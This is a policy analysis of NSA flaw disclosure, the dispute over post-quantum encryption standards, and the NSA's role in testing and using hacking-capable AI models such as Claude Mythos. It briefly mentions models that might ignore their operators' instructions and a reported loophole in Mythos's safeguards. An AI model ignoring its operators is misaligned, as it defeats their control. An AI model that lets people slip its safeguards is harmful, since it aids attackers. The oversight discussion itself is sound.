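Direct help to companies is harder to judge. The NSA helped Google after hackers broke into Google's systems. The law journal article *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) argued that this was justified because no other government agency had the necessary expertise, but it also noted the irony that the NSA had apparently been intercepting traffic between Google's data centres.

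### Testing the explanations

| Case | Main beneficiaries | How soon | Had the agency used it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables | Banks and government | Before the standard came out | Not against DES |
| SHA-0 | Users of digital signatures | Within two years of adoption | No evidence |
| BlueKeep | Users of older Windows versions | Unknown | Unknown |
| CVE-2020-0601 | Users of Windows 10 and recent servers | Unknown | Unknown |
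| Exchange flaws | Organisations running their own email | Soon after discovery, says the NSA | Unknown |
| SELinux | Linux and Android users | Not a flaw | Not applicable |
| Ghidra | Defenders and attackers | After years of internal use | Yes |

One explanation is that agencies disclose flaws that endanger their own governments. DES and SHA-0 were federal standards, and the NSA looks especially closely at software the government plans to use, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Patches Windows Vuln Discovered by the NSA*. But EternalBlue also endangered the Defense Department, and the NSA reportedly kept it for more than five years, so danger to the government may be a reason to disclose a flaw but isn't always enough. These cases also don't show whether the NSA would protect people whose products the government doesn't use, because governments use nearly all popular products.

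The likelihood that a rival will find the same flaw explains the Exchange reports well. Suppose a year's access through one of those flaws was worth 10 to the NSA, but Microsoft was going to patch it within a month anyway. One month's access would be worth about 0.8. With so many attackers searching Exchange, the chance that one of them would find the flaw in that month might be 10 percent. If the possible public loss was 200 and the agency weighted it at only 0.3, the expected loss would count as 6, so even an agency that mostly discounts harm to the public would disclose the flaw. This explanation works less well for DES, because outsiders took until 1990 to publish an attack that IBM knew by 1974.

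Low offensive value could explain the SHA-0 fix and perhaps the disclosure of the certificate flaw, but probably not the disclosure of BlueKeep. BlueKeep gave access to old Windows machines without a password, which would have been useful against many foreign targets. GCHQ may have had other ways into those machines, or may have decided after WannaCry that the flaw was too dangerous to keep. Without knowing which, it is reasonable to count BlueKeep as a case in which GCHQ probably put defence first and gave up some ability to spy.

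The three reports to Microsoft also came when defenders had more influence. The NCSC's chief executive decides Britain's hardest disclosure cases, and the NSA had created its Cybersecurity Directorate only three months before announcing the certificate flaw. But the NSA had a separate defensive directorate for most of the time it was using EternalBlue, and that directorate ran the secretariat of the disclosure process. A defensive unit therefore seems to help mainly when it can decide cases. The timing is weak evidence even for this, because WannaCry had embarrassed the agencies and Microsoft was publicly attacking them for stockpiling flaws, as Tech Monitor reported.

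### Which disclosures the public hears about

These cases show that the NSA and GCHQ sometimes put defence first, but not how often, because agencies choose which of their decisions to announce. The NSA wanted credit for reporting the certificate flaw partly to rebuild trust with security researchers, and it has an obvious reason not to announce the flaws it keeps. An agency that disclosed nearly every flaw it found could publicise the same few cases as one that kept half of them.

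The public record also leaves out some of the agencies' good work. Neuberger said the NSA had reported flaws to Microsoft before 2020 without accepting public credit, according to TechTarget. Those reports presumably contributed to the 91 percent disclosure rate that the agency claimed in 2015, but outsiders had no way to know they came from the NSA. Leaks and stolen tools mostly reveal the flaws an agency kept secret. The known cases may therefore make the NSA look worse than it is, even though it chooses which of its successes to publicise.

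The agencies could make their claims easier to check by publishing when they found each old flaw, when they first used it and when they reported it. The date of first use is the most sensitive, because it could expose old break-ins. The other two would reveal much less, but would still show how long the agencies waited before reporting each flaw.

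## Whether to trust the NSA's advice on post-quantum encryption

The NSA wants the government's most sensitive systems to switch to encryption that a quantum computer could not break. Most outside cryptographers agree that everyone should make this change. They disagree over whether to combine the main new method, ML-KEM, with an older one or use it by itself, as the NSA prefers. Bernstein, who sued for NIST's records of its dealings with the NSA on this subject, believes the agency is again using its influence to weaken public encryption.

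### Why encryption has to change

Most browsers and websites have long used elliptic curves or an older method such as RSA to agree on secret keys. Both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. The NSA (2024) told its suppliers that using longer keys would not fix this.

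Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. But a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so information that must stay secret for twenty years is already at risk. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that a 2026 executive order moved the federal deadline for adopting quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030.

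### How ML-KEM and hybrids work

ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret. For example, a browser creates a private key and a matching public key, and sends the public key to a server. The server uses that key to encrypt a random secret, then sends the encrypted secret back. Only the browser's private key can decrypt it.

The private key is a list of small numbers. The public key contains equations about those numbers, with small errors added. Suppose the private numbers are x = 3 and y = 4. Anyone who knows school algebra could find them from the exact equations x + 2y = 11 and 3x − y = 5. If the owner changes 11 to 12 and 5 to 4, the same algebra gives roughly x = 2.9 and y = 4.6, which round to 3 and 5 instead of 3 and 4.

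Anyone could solve this toy version by trying a few nearby values. ML-KEM-1024, the largest version, has 1,024 unknowns, and its arithmetic returns to zero at 3,329, as a clock does at 12, so the errors are much harder to remove. The two smaller versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-KEM-768, have fewer unknowns. Cryptographers call these lattice methods because solving the equations amounts to finding a nearby point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions.

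Somebody might still find a faster way to break ML-KEM, perhaps one that runs on an ordinary computer. A hybrid protects against this by running ML-KEM together with an older method, usually X25519, an elliptic-curve method that Bernstein designed. The browser and server mix the secrets from the two methods to make the session key. An attacker needs both secrets to compute that key, so the connection stays private as long as either method remains unbroken.

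### What the NSA requires

The NSA published its list of approved methods, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), in 2022. It applies to national security systems and so to the companies that supply them. The list's only method for agreeing keys in general use is ML-KEM-1024. Both ML-KEM-1024 and the companion method for digital signatures, ML-DSA-87, rely on lattices. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027. In slides from March 2026, an NSA official expected no major revisions to the list (Stern, 2026).

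The NSA says that under CNSA 2.0, hybrids "may be allowed or required due to protocol standards". IPsec, which many virtual private networks use, is one such case, because it would need substantial changes to begin a connection with a key as large as ML-KEM's. But for TLS, which protects web traffic, the agency expects suppliers to use ML-KEM-1024 alone.

Stern (2025) gave the agency's reasons at an earlier conference. The NSA wants to move quickly, and most hybrids would need new standards and more testing. A hybrid also adds no protection against quantum computers beyond what ML-KEM provides.

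That last point is correct, since a quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half anyway. However, it doesn't address the main purpose of a hybrid, which is to limit the damage if ML-KEM itself fails. The argument about speed has also become weaker since 2025. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved three hybrids for TLS, including one that uses ML-KEM-1024 (IESG, *Protocol Action*). In October NIST confirmed a way to certify products that use hybrids, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026). The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) directs agencies to prioritize replacing systems that can support neither post-quantum nor hybrid encryption, so it treats both as acceptable.

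### Whether ML-KEM has a backdoor

Critics of the NSA's advice make several charges. The most serious would be that somebody sabotaged ML-KEM, but no one has shown this. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that even the leading opponents of using ML-KEM alone do not claim it is broken today.

ML-KEM's origins make sabotage less likely than with Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA designed itself. An international team of academic and industry researchers, most of them in Europe, designed the original version, called Kyber. NIST chose it in 2022 after a public competition in which rival teams had strong reason to attack it.

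ML-KEM also leaves little room for a secret key like the one suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG. It makes new equations for each public key by scrambling a random seed with a standard function, so an insider has no constants like P and Q to choose.

The NSA will rely on ML-KEM for its own secrets. In an earlier edition of its guidance, the NSA (2024) said it had analysed the CNSA 2.0 methods itself and considered them suitable. The government's use of Dual_EC_DRBG was poor evidence that the generator was sound, because the NSA may have held the only key to any back door. But a weakness in ML-KEM would most likely be a mathematical shortcut that Chinese or Russian mathematicians could also find, so the NSA's decision to use ML-KEM is better evidence that it is sound.

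The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agency might know something that outsiders don't, as it did with the attack that DES was hardened against. Bernstein quotes an internal NSA history of an earlier period that discussed the advantages of "narrowing the encryption problem to a single, influential algorithm". The quote shows that people at the agency once considered this strategy, but not that they have applied it to ML-KEM.

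Kyber scrambled the output of the computer's random-number generator before using it as the secret. NIST dropped this step from ML-KEM because NIST already requires approved random-number generators. The other party to a connection can therefore see raw output from the generator, which somebody with a backdoor in the generator would need. The security researcher Jacob Appelbaum raised this problem during the TLS dispute, and the proposed standard now warns about it, citing the 2014 experiments on Dual_EC_DRBG. The change does not weaken ML-KEM when the generator is sound. But NIST's list of approved generators once included Dual_EC_DRBG, so it would have been sensible to keep the step as an extra safeguard.

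### The dispute over Kyber-512

Bernstein has also accused NIST of overstating the strength of Kyber-512, now ML-KEM-512. NIST wanted this version, the smallest, to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, a widely used cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Bernstein set out his objections in three posts in late 2023. The index on cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) describes the posts as debunking NIST's calculation.

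The best known attacks on lattice methods need a lot of arithmetic and also an enormous memory. Fetching data from a memory that size is slow and expensive, so a fair estimate has to include it. Bernstein argued that NIST had multiplied the two costs when it should have added them. Suppose each step of an attack takes 1,000 units of arithmetic and 1,000,000 units of fetching. The step costs 1,001,000 units in total. Multiplying the two numbers gives a billion, which makes the attack look about a thousand times harder than it is. (These numbers are illustrative.)

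NIST disagreed with Bernstein's analysis and said the question had no scientifically certain answer. It kept the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, when it published the standard in August 2024. Both sides could be partly right, because nobody has run an attack of this size and estimates of its difficulty depend on guesses about future hardware. Bernstein's arithmetic could be correct even if nobody is close to being able to break ML-KEM-512.

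The dispute matters little for the NSA's own systems, since CNSA 2.0 requires the largest version of ML-KEM. The most common hybrid uses the middle version. The dispute matters more for anyone who uses ML-KEM-512 alone, because it has the smallest margin for error and no second method protects the data if it fails. If Bernstein is right, NIST made a mistake in an area where it ought to have independent expertise, but that would not show that the NSA caused the mistake or that ML-KEM has a hidden flaw.

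### Whether using ML-KEM alone is imprudent

The case for hybrids does not depend on the NSA's motives. Bernstein (2026), in *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, calculates that researchers have broken 48 percent of the 69 methods that entered NIST's competition in 2017, and 36 percent of those that NIST selected for its second round. ML-KEM is safer than these figures suggest, because it has survived years of attacks that eliminated weaker entries. But the figures show that experts, including NIST's, often misjudge new methods.

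The clearest example is SIKE, a post-quantum method that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, included in a large experiment. Bernstein estimates that the experiment used SIKE for tens of millions of real connections. Researchers later found that an ordinary computer could break it, and one attack took 11 seconds even against larger keys. The users were still protected against ordinary computers because the experiment combined SIKE with elliptic-curve cryptography.

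Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that somebody breaks ML-KEM within twenty years, and a 50 percent chance that somebody can break X25519 by then, probably with a quantum computer. If the two risks are independent, a recorded connection that used a hybrid of both has a 2.5 percent chance of becoming readable, compared with 5 percent for ML-KEM alone. The hybrid's benefit shrinks as quantum computers become more likely, which is the best argument for the NSA's view that X25519, the older half, is temporary. The benefit is also smaller if one advance in mathematics could break both methods.

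The hybrid's added protection requires little extra data or computation. X25519 adds 32 bytes in each direction, while ML-KEM-768 needs 1,184 bytes one way and 1,088 the other, so the hybrid sends under 3 percent more data. Bernstein puts the total increase in cost, including computation, at about 7 percent for ML-KEM-512. The increase can matter more on a tiny device with a slow processor. Supporters of using ML-KEM alone also value simpler code, since every extra component can contain bugs. That advantage is limited for now, because browsers and public-facing servers will have to keep the older methods for years anyway. A hybrid can also protect users if a bug in new ML-KEM software leaks its secret.

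Bernstein cites an NSA programme that requires two independent layers of encryption so that a flaw in one product does not let an attacker in. The programme guards mainly against faulty products, and both layers can use the same mathematics, so it does not contradict CNSA 2.0. But it shows that the agency considers a second layer worthwhile when the information is valuable enough. The French and German cyber-security agencies have recommended hybrids.

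For websites and ordinary internet users, using ML-KEM alone adds a small risk for little benefit. It is more defensible on a closed network where every device is new and simplicity or speed matters most.

### The fight over a TLS standard

The NSA can use military purchasing to spread its preferences without ordering anyone to adopt them. Bernstein notes that the US military budget is approaching a trillion dollars a year and that the agency sets the encryption rules for military purchases. If companies must offer ML-KEM alone to win those contracts, they have a reason to get that option into general standards, and the same products may then reach everyone else. Juniper reportedly added Dual_EC_DRBG to its firewalls for a similar reason.

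The dispute centres on a document by Deirdre Connolly, of the company SandboxAQ, that explains how to use ML-KEM by itself in TLS. *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-07* (Connolly, 2026) gives as reasons simplicity, smaller keys or less computation, and regulations that require standalone post-quantum encryption. When Connolly introduced the proposal, she cited compliance with CNSA 2.0. She is one of three chairs of the IETF group responsible for TLS, but stepped aside from decisions about her own document.

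The IETF does not decide by majority vote. Chairs look for "rough consensus", which means they may go ahead over some objections but are supposed to consider them on their merits. The group first decides whether to adopt a document, then holds a "last call" for objections before publication. This one needed three:

| Stage | Responses | Chairs' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption call, spring 2025 | 20 for, 2 conditionally for, 7 against, by Bernstein's count | Consensus to adopt |
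| First last call, November 2025 | Less support and more opposition than before, according to Bernstein | No consensus to publish as written |
| Second last call, early 2026 | 21 for, 22 against, by Bernstein's count | A third call followed |
| Third last call, June to July 2026 | More for than against | Rough consensus to publish |

When co-chair Joseph Salowey announced the July decision, he wrote that raw numbers did not settle the matter. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with proven expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads work on post-quantum cryptography in a department of the European Commission, asked for the numbers and method behind this figure. Salowey answered that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release further detailed analysis.

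Bernstein had been appealing since the adoption call. *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a year of complaints to the chairs, the area directors above them, the IETF's steering group (the IESG) and finally the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). Officials rejected several filings over wording or format. One area director cited format rules that, according to Bernstein, the IETF announced only after he had filed. In October 2025 the chairs restricted his emails to the group for 30 days for "disruptive behavior". On 1 November the same area director considered the substance and agreed with the chairs within hours of being asked. The IAB denied Bernstein's most recent appeal on 30 June 2026.

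The IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. Melnikov's *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review*, written for the IETF's security directorate, rated the document "Ready". When the comment period closed, the document was waiting for the IESG's decision, and it is unclear whether the IESG has since approved it. The hybrid version has apparently moved faster. Kernel-Error's German technical blog post *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026) links hybrid ML-KEM in TLS to a published IETF document, RFC 10024.

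Supporters of publication think the critics exaggerate what is at stake. The document on standalone ML-KEM would be informational, not an official standard. The registry of TLS methods would list the method with an "N" under "Recommended", which means the IETF takes no position on whether it is suitable, while the most common hybrid has a "Y". Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, adds that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, already supports both but turns on only the hybrid by default, so both ends of a connection must change their settings to use ML-KEM alone. He doubts that blocking the document would prevent anyone from using ML-KEM alone.

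The cryptographer Tanja Lange objected that readers will treat any IETF publication as an endorsement, whatever its status in the registry. She is probably right about some buyers, who may check only that a document exists. Other standards bodies, including 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards, had asked for a document they could cite. But so far, purchasing power has produced an extra option that is off by default, and the recommended method is still a hybrid. Bernstein's warning would look much stronger if browsers or large websites began to prefer ML-KEM alone because government suppliers had already built it.

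Bernstein's charge of unfairness has some support. The chairs relied on a fraction that nobody else can reproduce, and officials spent months on the format of his complaints. But the chairs also refused to publish the document after the first last call, and later changes satisfied the technical objections of at least one critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar. Dukhovni complained that public campaigns had drawn in people who did not otherwise take part, which gave the chairs a legitimate reason not to rely on raw totals. The evidence supports a complaint about poor transparency better than it supports Bernstein's claim that the chairs faked the consensus. It does not show that the NSA directed their decisions; the agency's known influence came from its published buying rules.

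### The December 2026 guidance

On 2 December 2026, after AI companies found new weaknesses in encryption, the NSA issued an advisory urging operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. For those systems, the advisory refers to CNSA 2.0, which allows hybrids where a protocol calls for them but does not generally require them.

The advisory also complicates the case for the most common hybrid, which uses the elliptic curve X25519. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's wording that 256-bit curves, including X25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. If so, X25519 may add little protection, though the hybrid would still be no weaker than ML-KEM alone. Valsorda thinks a larger curve, P-384, might be adequate for a while. One of the hybrids the IETF approved in June combines P-384 with ML-KEM-1024,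 the version the NSA requires.

Outside experts support the NSA's main advice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) found that Anthropic's new attack on lattice methods would need far more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption and using the highest security level that each application can support. A company can therefore adopt ML-KEM without having to trust the NSA.

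But the group also encourages hybrids, which the NSA does not. It recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and wants NIST to prioritise standardising more of them. If elliptic curves are failing sooner than expected, the best partner for ML-KEM may be another post-quantum method that does not use lattices. This would use more resources than adding X25519, but the second method could keep protecting users after quantum computers arrive.

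## The NSA as both tester and user of advanced AI models

In June 2026 President Trump made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special government testing. The agency also wants to use the same hacking abilities in its own work. Journalists have reported that it is trying out Anthropic's Claude Mythos on American military networks and testing how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

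### How testing moved towards the security agencies

Governments first had civilian bodies test advanced AI. The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, and Britain opened one the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

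Both institutes later dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to reflect a focus on crime and national security, but it stayed in the civilian department for science and technology. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

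The testing continued under the new name. In May 2026 the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But CAISI is small for the job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

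### What the June order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, partly in response to Mythos. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a testing process that covers only a model's hacking ability:

1. A company asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, design these tests together.
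3. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting CISA and two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
4. The company may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

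Read strictly, the third step has the NSA director decide where to set the threshold. But Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets the step as covering decisions about individual models too.

The law puts NIST in charge of federal encryption standards and gives the NSA an advisory role. The order reverses these roles. NIST is only consulted on the design of the tests, and the NSA director does not have to consult it about the threshold.

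The order also rules out any mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a company could apparently release a model even if the testers objected. It might still hold back, because companies know they could face legal and financial retaliation, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out.

The government soon held models back by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The department apparently acted on a tip from another company that adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' safeguards. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic and the government had strengthened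 the models' security. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials set out the details of the voluntary process in a separate framework, which they finished by the order's 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A few days later, the White House reviewed it with these and other companies, but said it had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

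Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework involves several agencies and covers only closed models, which the developer keeps on its own computers. It does not clearly define which models are advanced or risky enough to be covered. It requires secure storage during the 30-day review, limits which employees may use a model, and calls for detailed logs of who uses it.

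The logs could show whether NSA staff had used a test model for spying, but only if somebody outside the agency may read them. Leaving out open models, which anybody can download and modify, also creates a gap. Testing these models early would be especially useful because nobody can recall them after release.

Companies outside the meetings know little more than the public. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. A company that doesn't know the rules cannot easily tell whether officials are treating it fairly.

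The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

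### The end of CAISI's public reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, which still allowed CAISI to test models privately. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, this was a pause while the administration put the order into effect. The pause came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

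Concern about misuse is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting a dangerous answer out of a model, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall score or a report on a Chinese model that anybody can already download. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) pointed out that CAISI's public reports had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and helped American businesses avoid them. Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together, with CAISI publishing as much as possible.

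Some officials also complained that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI has since weakened. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months. His predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

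In early November, five months after the pause began, the centre was still not publishing its research. It also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence the findings, while supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more attention and money.

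NIST still does some of its own testing. In July it opened a separate programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar tool.

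The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie, notes that it also turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model had produced two. The ability to build attacks may matter more to an intelligence agency than the ability to find flaws, because reliable exploits used to take a long time to build.

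Schneier and Lie were more cautious about the total. Anthropic had not said how often Mythos reported flaws that did not exist, and somebody has to check every report. They also expected the model to do worse on unusual software, such as the programs that run medical devices, unless the person using it was an expert in the field.

They also objected that one private company was choosing which critical systems got defended first. A hospital whose software supplier was not in the group had to wait and had no say. The Internet Governance Project, which studies how the internet is run, was more positive. It argued that Glasswing let defenders find and fix thousands of flaws without waiting for a slow government body, but said the way Anthropic ran the group "needs to evolve".

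Anthropic's choices also affect what the NSA can do. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in its own product, the NSA loses any access that depended on that flaw. But Anthropic also gave the NSA early access to its model, so the agency could look for flaws while the software companies were trying to remove them. American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can mostly decide whom to tell about a flaw, but a company that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to refuse an agency's request for early notice.

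Mythos was not unique for long. OpenAI held back its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for similar reasons. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that were already public.

### How the NSA uses the models

The NSA gained access to Mythos even though it belongs to the Defense Department, which designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. The department did so after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it work with the company, and a federal judge has temporarily blocked parts of the department's action.

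Most of what the public knows about this work comes from unnamed officials. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use Mythos. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, emphasised the offensive side of the report. But Small Wars Journal's summary of the same story, *Financial Times* (2026), described the agency's use of the model in offensive missions as unconfirmed.

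Later that month, journalists reported that the NSA had used Mythos in its own tests to find several vulnerabilities in its systems. The headline of ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) makes these tests sound like a break-in.

According to Defense One, The New York Times reported in August, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and seeing how well the model could identify weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. These reports make it likely that the NSA has tried the model for both of its missions, but they do not establish that it has used Mythos to break into a foreign network.

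The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which models the agency had, or whether any company had provided an unreleased one. He promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Kosiba once worked in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's elite hacking group, and in July he led the effort to restore its old name, as Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*.

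Kosiba was carrying out official policy. Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also requires the systems these agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable.

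Under the June order, the government may see a covered model up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. An agency that used this time to look for flaws in common software would have up to a month's lead over the people who could fix them. The order allows the framework to restrict how officials use the models, so the framework may forbid such searches, but the public cannot check whether it does.

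### What happens to a flaw the NSA finds this way

If the NSA uses Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a commercial product, it should submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, as it would if an analyst had found it. The order does not mention that process or change its rules. But officials designed the process for far fewer flaws than Mythos could find, and the government disclosed 39 in fiscal year 2023.

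Suppose AI models give the NSA 3,000 qualifying flaws a year. Over about 250 working days, each agency that wanted a say would have to assess 12 new flaws a day. If the agencies disagreed about only 5 percent, 150 cases a year would go to the review board, which is 12 or 13 at each monthly meeting. The board could perhaps handle that many, but it would have little time to question what the NSA told it about each one.

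A backlog would leave flaws secret and unfixed while they waited for review, even though nobody had decided to keep them that way. Officials could reverse this by disclosing each flaw automatically after a few weeks unless the board voted to keep it secret. They would then need to review only the flaws that an agency really wanted to keep.

A large supply of flaws also makes each one less valuable to the NSA. If the agency has 30 ways into the same foreign mail server, it loses little by disclosing most of them. In the retention rule, V > w × p × L, this lowers V, while rivals with similar models raise p. Both changes favour disclosure. However, if companies also patch faster, the NSA may want to keep more flaws in reserve, since any of them could soon stop working.

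Disclosing every flaw at once would cause a different problem, because a software maker that received hundreds of reports in a week could not fix them all. The order's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is meant to help by checking which flaws are real and deciding which patches should come first. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies take part voluntarily.

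The order does not require the NSA to give the clearinghouse the flaws it finds, or bar the agency from using the ones that companies report. If a company told the clearinghouse about a flaw in somebody else's product before telling the maker, the NSA might learn of the flaw while it could still be exploited. A rule against using these reports for spying would remove the temptation to exploit such flaws and probably make companies more willing to report them.

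The Internet Governance Project opposes the clearinghouse altogether. It points to an earlier federal programme for sharing signs of cyberattacks, in which participation fell by 65 percent after 2020. By 2024 only 18 federal bodies and 87 others were using it. This is a fair warning, but companies may have more reason to take part in the clearinghouse, because information about unpatched flaws is much more valuable to defenders than most of what the earlier programme shared. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for 2027, and warned that hackers would want to steal the sensitive data the government was collecting.

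### Who should lead the testing

The best argument for the NSA as a tester of AI models is that it knows how to attack. A tester who has never broken into a protected network may not recognise when a model has learned to do so. On the web page for its *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the agency claims "a hacker mindset" and decades of experience with AI. The centre, formerly called the AI Security Center, works to protect national security systems and the defence industry.

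The NSA could also test models on security flaws that only it knows about. A model may do well on a public test because the answers were in its training data, but it cannot have memorised these flaws. If it finds one, that is strong evidence of real skill. It is also evidence that other people could soon find the flaw, so the agency should reconsider keeping it secret. It is not publicly known whether the NSA runs such tests or would act on the results.

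Some of the results need to stay secret. Merve Hickok, head of the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy, opposes the NSA's role. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classified testing keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect.

Speed is another argument for having the NSA test models, since companies release new ones every few weeks and the other agencies are ill-equipped to keep up. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. The NSA has escaped steep cuts, although the administration purged its leadership in 2025. This makes the NSA the most practical choice for now. But the administration itself made most of the cuts at the other agencies, so they are a weak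 reason to make the arrangement permanent.

Hickok's case for a civilian lead is mainly about accountability. When the US government checks drugs or cars, it publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the auditors who criticised NIST's dependence on the NSA in 1993. She also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify an AI system for their use. That seems right, especially for countries whose officials the agency spies on.

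The June order's narrow focus is another reason to want a civilian body. A model that is poor at hacking might still be good at helping somebody make a biological weapon, or might ignore its operators' instructions. The NSA's classified tests are not designed to find these dangers. CAISI is better placed to look for them, but cannot currently tell the public what it finds.

The arguments for the NSA are mostly reasons for it to help with the tests. They do not justify letting its director decide which models are covered or keeping every result secret. NSA staff could write and run the hacking tests while a civilian official made the final decision and published any results that would not help an attacker. But that official would need experts able to challenge the NSA. NIST lacked such experts when it accepted Dual_EC_DRBG, and a centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director would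 be in a similar position.

### The Super Intelligence Force

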